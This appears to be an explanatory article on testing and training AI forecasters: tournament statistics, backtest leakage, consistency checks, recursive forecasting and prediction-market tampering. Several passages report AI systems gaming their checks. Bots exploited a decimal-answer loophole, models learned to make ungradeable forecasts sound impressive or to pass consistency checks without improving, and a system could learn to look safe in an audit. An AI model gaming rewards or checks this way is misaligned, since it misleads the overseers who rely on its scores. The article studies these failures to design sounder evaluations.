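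Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout the first four results, even though those results seem to show the bots falling further behind. The improvement since then is too large to be luck, and it means further comparisons need more questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the standard deviation was about 42 points, but the gap was so wide that 35 questions would have been enough to detect it.

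In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a 0.26-point lead for the professionals in the summer tournament, with a p-value of 0.935. This means two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. Confirming such a small gap would take more than 37,000 questions, even with the spring tournament's lower standard deviation. The change from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784).

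Counting wins is an unreliable shortcut to a verdict. The professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, a share that would come up less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. But the bots often won by larger margins. A forecaster can also win more questions by exaggerating. If an event has a 92% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% will usually beat the accurate forecast of 92%.

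The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. With 100 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 45. A weak link between all the questions can do more damage. If every pair has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they all depend a little on the same economy, even an unlimited number of questions is worth no more than 20 unrelated ones. A tester then has to spread the questions over several periods, and no amount of question-writing shortens the wait.

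Metaculus gave some related questions in the bot tournament a lower weight for this reason. Forecasters' results can be related too. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the spring, but their results were not independent, because they answered the same questions, could see each other's forecasts and could discuss them in the comments.

### Where AI forecasters stand

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and could not reject it. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't prove that the accuracy is equal. To establish parity, a tester would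 have to name a gap too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Metaculus' spring result would meet that standard for a gap of five points, but not two.

New entries can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. Dominus explains that rankings on market questions have mostly settled by then, although only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there. A preliminary leaderboard ranks entries after about ten days, once 225 of the questions generated from data series have resolved. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. Questions generated from data series may suit language models because answering them requires looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

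The human forecasts in the comparison are a single set made by 39 superforecasters on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. The two kinds carry equal weight in the overall score, so the 57 market questions account for half of the superforecasters' result.

Good Judgment objects that the benchmark forecasts were collected once, two years ago, from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals. If Good Judgment is right, the benchmark understates what superforecasters can do. No results from the Institute's autumn round seem to have appeared yet, and Good Judgment expects another one-off exercise to have the same flaw.

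Metaculus' tournaments avoid most of these problems, because current bots and professionals who can confer answer the same questions in the same weeks. In July, Good Judgment could still cite these tournaments as evidence that people led by a large margin, but the spring and summer results don't support that. Hatch anticipates this objection by saying that Metaculus' professionals are not superforecasters. Forecasters must answer at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open to be considered for that title. Nobody has yet published a comparison of current AI systems and a working team of superforecasters on a large set of shared questions.

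On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The cup attracts hundreds of entrants, not necessarily the best human forecasters, and places near the top can change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard from 20 August with bots in first, fourth and fifth place and a person in second. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

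The best AI systems, and only those, are therefore about level with strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament into one team, the team trailed the professionals by 12 points. Individual bots are catching up too. Only four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

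### Training on late and noisy rewards

Noise and delay are a bigger problem in training, which needs thousands of verdicts. A model that solves a mathematics problem can get its reward within seconds and then try the same problem again, but an event happens only once. In the example with forecasts of 70% and 60%, the better forecast gets the worse reward three times in ten. These errors average out over many questions, but not over several forecasts on the same question, because a single outcome determines all the rewards.

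*FutureWorld* trained a model to forecast real events and rewarded it only once the outcomes were known. At eight each evening, the system collected questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. It typically found about 2,000 and kept 500. The model searched the web and made four forecasts on each question. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looked up the answers, calculated the Brier scores and updated the model.

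On average, 35.65% of the questions had no answer by then, because a website was slow to publish it or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discarded them. At that rate, eight days of training produced about 2,600 usable outcomes, a small number for reinforcement learning. Discarding late answers could also bias the training. If postponed events are less likely to happen at all, too many of the remaining questions resolve as "yes".

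The researchers tracked improvement in their three models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, by saving a copy of each after every day and giving all the copies the same 500 new questions. Later copies generally did better, with gains in most subject areas. The trained models also outperformed the untrained ones on a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and some beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search on that test.

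It is less certain what the models learned, because they could look up prediction markets during their searches and may partly have learned to find and copy the odds. The researchers leave this question open. All 500 test questions came from a single day, so news that affected many of them would have affected every copy's score.

A longer wait would also cause a problem because the model keeps changing. Reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that earned better rewards, but by the time a reward arrives, the model may no longer reason that way. With daily updates, the model that learns from a forecast is about one update newer than the model that made it when the answer comes the next day, and would be about 180 updates newer after a six-month wait. Developers can give less weight to old answers that the current model would be unlikely to produce, but the more the model has changed,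 the fewer useful answers remain. They could also stop updating the model until the outcomes are known, but a six-month wait would then allow only two rounds of training a year. FutureWorld lists longer delays as a problem for future work.

### From months to years

Almost all of this evidence is about short waits. Metaculus' spring questions resolved between January and May, and the cup covers four months.

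There is a little evidence about how well people forecast over longer periods. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, including some on 38 questions that would resolve by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, though 38 questions are only enough to detect a large difference. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting research closely, identifies just one study of forecasts over 25 years, and it covers only people.

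AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a comparable record. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. A contest next year will test slightly longer waits. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites people and AI agents to forecast roughly 35 events whose outcomes will be known by the end of 2027. If scores vary as much as they did in Metaculus' spring tournament, 35 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 8.5 points, which is several times the latest gaps between bots and professionals.

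A good record on short questions may not carry over to long ones, because errors that hardly matter over three months can grow over ten years. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. The forecaster will put the chance that it falls within three months at 3%, when it is really 6%, and the chance that it falls within ten years at 70%, when it is really 91%. Each short question gives very little information about the error, so by the formula above, a tester would need about 2,000 three-month questions to distinguish this forecaster from one who knows the true rate, but only about 57 ten-year questions.

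Short-range and long-range questions may also need different methods. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That makes sense for a question that closes in a few weeks, but over decades small changes add up. Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics this year, and it did. Some experts regard all these misses as a single piece of bad luck, since progress in different AI abilities is correlated. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies, which works well elsewhere, fails in a field that changes this fast. The record is too short to show which explanation is right.

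Rankings based on long-term questions can also mislead while some of the questions are still open. If there are 100 unrelated questions about whether an event will happen within five years, each with a 20% chance, about four of the events will have happened after one year, and only those four questions will have an answer. A ranking based on them favours forecasters who overstate the chances. To avoid this, the organiser can leave each question out of the ranking until its planned closing date, even if the answer arrives early, but then the first ranking takes five years.

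### Fewer chances to probe the checker

Noise and delay have the advantage of making flaws in the check hard to find by trial and error. An agent that writes code can run a test suite hundreds of times in an afternoon and see immediately which tricks pass. A forecaster has to wait for the questions to resolve, and even then luck obscures the result. If a trick improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question, and the improvement varies as much as in the 70% and 60% example, the forecaster needs about 660 outcomes to be reasonably sure of noticing that it works. The mathematics judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment collapsed after about 450 rounds of training. If each round had needed a day's wait for outcomes, that would have taken about 15 months.

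The protection is only partial. Training can drift towards a trick that raises the average score, long before anyone could confirm that the trick works. Noise also hides the trick from the organiser. A bot that gained one point per question from a flaw in Metaculus' procedure would be as hard to spot from its scores as the professionals' lead was in the spring.

Waiting also doesn't help against flaws that a forecaster can find by reading the rules. Metaculus set up some questions to allow decimal answers when only whole numbers were possible, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Some bot makers noticed and had their bots put all the probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. This raised the bots' scores without making them better at predicting deliveries. People who had to draw their forecasts on a screen could hardly do the same. Metaculus now converts such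 questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

Developers can also avoid the wait by backtesting their systems on past events. Several startups do this repeatedly with the same events, according to the Hindustan Times. Because the outcomes are already known, developers can score the forecasts immediately and repeat the test as often as their resources allow.

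## Substitutes for waiting: backtests, consistency checks and chained forecasts

Outcomes seemed hard to fool mainly because nobody knows them when the forecast is made. In a backtest, the answer already exists, often on many web pages, and the tester has to keep it from the forecaster. Developers who don't want to wait can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities agree with one another, or score today's forecast against a later forecast.

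### How answers leak into a backtest

The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the forecaster has seen no news. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller couldn't grade the reply yet. Backtests have the same problem when they reuse old questions that have already resolved. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster that knows the test is in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

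Questions written from news reports after the event are often suspiciously specific. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even simple programs that looked for such patterns answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for that data, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as a rough guide. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, which responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date for the meeting, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

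Telling a language model not to use information from after a given date doesn't reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic figures from a past date, such as May 2005, and asked for the US interest rate a year later. The prompt told them not to use any other information from after May 2002. A second prompt kept the figures and the 2002 limit but moved the date to long after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should have given similar forecasts in both cases, but none of the models tested did.

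### What date filters let through

Forecasting agents usually search the web, so most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this practice in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched for pages from before each question opened, on Google for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and on DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. They collected about 100 pages per question on each engine and used a language model to rate how much later information each page revealed. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had one that gave the answer directly. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings exactly matched human ones 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

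Many of the pages had changed since their publication date. For a question about North Korean missile launches, the filter returned a database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also be informative, since a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 that doesn't mention a war suggests that there wasn't one.

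El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only pages that contained major later information or the answer, it was 0.108. An ordinary backtest would probably overstate accuracy less, because many questions have no such page and any revealing pages would be mixed with dozens of harmless ones.

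Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided that limitation in *FORECASTGYM*. Every two days, they recorded the results from four search services while 150 prediction-market questions were open in September 2026. After the events, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, using date filters where available, and gave the results to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Search results given to Gemini | Questions where later information all but stated the outcome | Brier score (lower is better) |
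|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched afterwards with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public. Exa's filter was useless because it let through every undated page, and 61% of the pages were undated. Across all 144 settled questions, the market's prices scored 0.176, and every model that used the recorded evidence did worse. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a backtest with Tavily's or Exa's filter would have made Gemini look better than the market when it was worse.

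Recorded search results solve this problem, but somebody has to collect them before the event, and testing an agent that searches differently means waiting for new questions. Even when the stored pages are old, a current search engine can reveal later events by how it ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

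Training on resolved questions makes leaks more dangerous. A model that finds a page updated with the outcome gets a nearly perfect Brier score, so training reinforces the kind of search that found it.

### Measuring a leak and correcting for it

Freezing search results doesn't remove what a model memorised in training. Testers usually check for memorised answers by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* why this comparison is misleading. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions that resolved sooner. A model's training data is legitimately more useful for predicting the weeks just after its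 cutoff than later months. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't separate this effect from leakage without an outside reference, however many forecasts and outcomes they have.

They also show that even a vague memory of the outcome can make a forecaster look much more accurate. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth cuts the score by a fraction w(2 − w).

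An exact training cutoff can serve as the outside reference. Without memorised outcomes, a model's accuracy should decline gradually across that date, so a sudden drop suggests that it had memorised earlier outcomes. The tester can also use a second model that has seen none of the outcomes and whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. To estimate the leak, the tester subtracts the second model's change in accuracy across the cutoff from the suspect model's change, then adds the estimate to the suspect model's Brier score to correct it.

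To test the first approach, Zhang and Stadie planted a leak in one of two copies of a model. Both copies were trained on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The method found a drop in accuracy of 0.052 at the right date in the copy with the leak, and no significant drop in the other. The drop was larger than the leak's true average benefit of 0.024 because the planted outcomes were mostly "no", which taught the model to lean toward "no" and made its later forecasts worse.

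The method is therefore better at finding a leak than at measuring its size. Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, a drop of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five models that looked suspicious on the usual comparison showed no significant leakage after correction with a second model, but those tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' advantage over the market was 0.017, so a leak too small to detect could easily change a ranking.

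*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a procedure for finding leaks in a forecaster's written reasoning. The procedure splits the reasoning into single claims, works out when each became public, and estimates how much each claim influenced the prediction. It would miss a forecaster that remembers the answer but leaves it out of its explanation.

### Checking forecasts against each other

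A consistency check doesn't need an outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and, when asked separately, gives the Republicans 60% too. If one of the two is certain to win, the probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. Whichever party wins, the two Brier scores will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so the forecaster would have done better to give each party 50%, for a total of 0.50.

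A gambler could also profit from the mistake. If the gambler sells the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, and the winning ticket pays $1, the gambler collects $1.20 and pays out $1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use such guaranteed profits to measure inconsistency, though their betting rules are slightly different. One of their ten checks tests conditional probabilities. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning the nomination and, if nominated, a 40% chance of winning the election should give a 20% chance of both.

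They compared inconsistency with Brier scores for forecasters based on eight language models. A correlation near 1 in the table means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last row shows how well errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, predicted the same Brier scores.

| Measure | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions written from news |
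|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy very well, but the combined checks predicted it only slightly better than the exam did. (With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.) Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the result. The study also tested few forecasters, and the models are now old.

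A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Suppose the Democrats have a 10% chance of winning and the Republicans 90%, but a forecaster gives the Democrats 90% and the Republicans 10%. Those probabilities add up to 100%, yet the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.73 per question. The inconsistent forecaster who gave both parties 60% has an expected score of only 0.26. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes several of the ten checks without knowing anything about politics.

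This weakness matters once somebody optimizes for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that several groups already train models to give coherent probabilities.

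Real outcomes can help prevent this. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. For each question they generated related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and to revise the probabilities together. They rewarded it for consistency, for staying close to the original forecasts and for accuracy on questions with known outcomes. On new questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

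Consistency alone helped much less. A language model that reconciled the forecasts without this training made them perfectly consistent but worsened their Brier score by 4%. Adjusting the numbers mathematically until they were consistent improved the score by 2.8%, and averaging ten separate forecasts on the same question improved it by 6.6%. When Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their method, its improvement shrank to 2.7%, so the model seems to have learned to judge which forecast had the better evidence. The original forecaster's news came through the date filter of another search service, Perplexity. Nobody seems to have audited that filter in the same way, and if it leaks, revising related forecasts together could spread a leaked answer among them.

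It is unclear how much inconsistency remains in current models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested markets consistently. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so consistency checks detect fewer.

### Scoring a forecast against a later forecast

Consistency also applies over time. If a forecaster says 40% today but expects to say 60% next week, it should say 60% now. A forecast can change as news arrives, but the direction of the change should not be predictable from the forecast itself. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for this by checking whether their earlier probabilities predict how they later revise them, though a model that never revises its probabilities passes.

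The same principle lets a later forecast stand in for the outcome. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance today, and next month's polls will either raise it to 80% or lower it to 40%, with equal probability. A forecaster scored by the squared difference from next month's honest forecast does best by saying 60%, the average of the two. Saying 60% would also earn the best expected Brier score against the election result, but the score against next month's forecast arrives sooner and is less noisy.

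*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* tested a related idea by rewarding small models for matching current Polymarket prices. After training on up to 512 questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices on new questions than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, the thesis also found that models learned much faster from exact probabilities than from simulated yes/no outcomes. But rewarding a model for matching the market penalizes it when its own forecast would be more accurate than the market price. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses instead using later market prices or a model's own later predictions, which contain new information, but warns that a poor forecaster's predictions may be too noisy.

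*Recursive forecasting*, which Arun published in April 2026 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the idea to a chain of forecasts. It is meant for models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. Arun imagines such a model, trained on real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. Another AI system had immediately graded its longer-range forecasts, so the model learned to make those sound impressive, even though it could have made accurate ones. In Arun's example, the developers want to forecast an election on 7 November:

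1. On 7 August, they ask the model what it will say on 7 September about the forecast it will make on 7 October.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. They compare the answer with the one from August and reward the August forecast accordingly.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win and use the answer to reward the September forecast.
4. On 7 November, the election result determines the reward for the October forecast.

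Suppose the model gives the eventual winner 60% in August, 55% in September and 70% in October. Each forecast is penalized by the squared difference between it and the next one, and the last by the squared difference between it and the outcome. The penalties are 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.09. Only the last depends directly on the election. But if the October forecast has to be accurate to score well, the September forecast has to predict an accurate forecast, and so does the August one.

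The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established technique in reinforcement learning. A program that learns a game this way doesn't wait for the final result to correct its estimate of a position. It moves the estimate towards the one it makes a step later:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, the August forecast of 60% would move to 59.5% after the September forecast of 55%. The full formula also includes rewards along the way and can discount later ones, but the election example has neither. Temporal difference learning is meant to improve a program's estimates, while Arun mainly wants to give a model that can already forecast well a reason to do so, by explaining how the rewards work. The method might therefore help even before any training, but Arun's post proposes it without experiments, and nobody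 seems to have published a test yet.

### When the chain breaks

Arun names several conditions for the method to work. The most important is that the final reward comes from the real outcome. Otherwise, the model could say 70% every month, whatever the polls showed, and every forecast would match the next. Arun therefore advises against relying on the method if AI systems might gain control of the rewards or tamper with the measurements before the chain ends. Another condition is that the forecasts don't have much effect on the event.

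The model has to believe that the developers will carry out the plan. If it suspects that it is being tested and that no later comparison will follow, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. Arun also warns against using the forecasts as a training target for another AI system. If developers rewarded that system whenever the forecaster predicted that it would pass a safety audit, they would encourage it to find ways to look safe in the audit.

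Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimism and adds two percentage points at each step. The October forecast is then two points too high, and the August forecast six. With 24 monthly steps, the first forecast would be 48 points too high. Training should reduce this bias, because the model would lose reward for forecasts that exceed the next one by two points on average. A mistake introduced only in the last forecast is harder to correct, because every earlier forecast can match it and earn full reward until the outcome is known.

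*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters even if the outcome is never known. People forecast one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. Most participants are paid according to how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them, and the last few receive a flat fee. The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen the most information.

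Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under this scoring rule, honesty is each participant's best strategy if everyone else is honest too. The proof also assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence. If they all ignore their evidence and repeat the same number, nobody improves on anyone else and they all score zero, which makes this kind of agreement less attractive. But if participants agree on a wrong number, there is still no outcome to check it against. Copies of one AI model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with separate information.

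All three shortcuts replace the outcome, permanently or temporarily, with something the forecaster may know or control. In a backtest, the forecaster may have already seen the answer. In consistency checks and chained forecasts, it supplies some of the numbers used to grade it. These methods can still identify a poor forecaster quickly and with little effort. But a developer who trains a model to pass them needs new questions and real outcomes to find out whether the model's forecasts have improved.

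## Tampering with the event or with the record of it

Testing forecasts on new questions against real outcomes is fair only if the forecaster can't control the outcome or how it is recorded. Someone who has predicted a fire can change the event by lighting one, or change only the record by getting the fire service to log a false alarm as a fire. Both are deliberate acts separate from the forecast, whereas a prediction of a bank run can start the run just by being published.

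Most of the evidence comes from prediction markets. A trader who buys a contract in effect makes a forecast with a reward attached, and has a financial incentive to increase that reward, much as training pushes an AI system to increase its own. According to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026), critics in several countries accuse Polymarket of creating incentives for misconduct, such as insider dealing and starting fires to win bets.

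Instead of tampering, economists have mostly studied price manipulation, in which a trader buys contracts to make an event look more likely than it is. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such attempts faded quickly or made prices more accurate, since better-informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator. Those traders lose their bets if the manipulator changes the outcome instead.

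### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract on whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled each one by comparing two single readings from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. If the price was slightly below its starting level in the last few seconds, someone who had bet on "up" could therefore buy enough Bitcoin to push it above that level and win the bet. The record would be accurate, because the price really would be higher at that moment.

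The researchers looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared the eight weeks after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026 with a period in 2025 before Polymarket offered any contracts of this type. They measured the gap between purchases and sales in each ten-second interval. Relative to the rest of the five minutes, the gap in the final ten seconds was 50% larger than before the launch. This increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods that were still near even odds just before the end, when a push was most likely to matter. About a quarter of the price move in these periods reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should last.

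Dai and colleagues labelled 1,613 of 16,073 periods as manipulated because the final gap was at least 16 times the typical gap earlier in the same period. The table shows how often the less likely side won when a late push favoured it.

| Chance of the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins after a late push in its favour | Underdog's wins in normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
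| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

Any burst of trading against the favourite would cause some upsets, whatever the motive, so the table alone doesn't prove intent. The main innocent explanation, that firms selling the contracts were buying Bitcoin to offset their risk, fits the trades poorly. Those firms would have bought gradually as the risk built up, but the trades came in a single burst at the end. The firms would also have had almost nothing to offset when one side was more than 90% certain to win, because a small change in Bitcoin's price then hardly affects the contract's value.

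Dai and colleagues attribute the pushes to 821 of about 243,000 accounts. These accounts gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. The true profit is uncertain because the researchers picked out the accounts by their winnings in those same periods, and some may belong to people who were merely lucky. The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and anything the traders lost on the Bitcoin they bought.

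Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way and attracted heavy trading, but the gap in its final ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. The researchers attribute this to the longer period, over which the price usually moves too far from its starting level for one push to bring it back. In their model, a push can decide the outcome only if earlier buy and sell orders are almost equal in number. If each order were equally likely to be a buy or a sell, the numbers would be equal half the time after two orders, a quarter of the time after ten and 8% after a hundred. Traders who know something about Bitcoin's value make a tie even less likely, because they all trade in the same direction.

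That may not be the whole explanation. If the price follows a random walk, its typical move grows with the square root of time, so tripling the period makes near-ties only about 40% rarer. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute contract existed, when traders may not yet have discovered the trick.

Averaging the price was a more direct repair. On 30 July, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study, Polymarket announced that it would stop using single readings. Since 14 August, the five-minute contract has used average prices over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the result by only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, underdogs with a chance of 10% or less won 27% of the time after a large late push in their favour. In the next 79 days, they won 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in normal periods.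 The accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the change made $8,000 after it. Accounts that had been lucky would have stopped winning too, so the win rates are better evidence than the profits. Dai and colleagues found little sign that anyone had started spreading the push over the whole minute instead.

### Heating a thermometer

In Paris, the suspected tampering was with the record. Polymarket ran daily contracts on the city's highest temperature and settled them with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). That evening it jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity dropped abruptly. The station had recorded a similar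 jump of about 4°C on the evening of 6 April. Each spike set that day's high. An analytics firm cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike.

One trader bet $119 that the high on 15 April would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The price implied that the bet had about a 0.6% chance of winning. On 6 April, an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 on a high of 21°C, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. People staked about $1.4 million in total on the two days' contracts, and each day's total was more than double the usual.

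Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on the data and on physical findings on one instrument, but it has not made those findings public. Weather enthusiasts and traders suspect someone used a hairdryer or a lighter. The station stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence and without a camera, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd readings, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough.

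Paris cybercrime prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, partly because of concerns about manipulation (Kar-Gupta, *France blocks access to Polymarket website*, 2026). Polymarket says it is talking to the prosecutors. No arrests or charges seem to have been reported, so the tampering remains a strong suspicion. Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

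A false reading also worsens the score of anyone who forecast the weather well. A forecaster who gave a 95% chance that the high on 15 April would be 18°C would have received a Brier score of 0.9025, and knowing more about Parisian weather wouldn't have improved it.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport, so it still relied on a single source. If it took the middle reading from three stations, a cheat would have to heat two of them. Using the day's average temperature instead of its maximum would also help. The maximum depends on a single moment, whereas a 5°C spike that rises and fades within an hour adds only about 0.1°C to the average.

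Combining sources didn't protect the Bitcoin contract. Chainlink already took middle values from many sources, but traders who profit from price differences between exchanges keep the exchanges' prices close together. Pushing the price on the largest exchange can therefore move the combined price too. More sources protect against a false record, but they don't help if somebody has changed the event that all of them measure.

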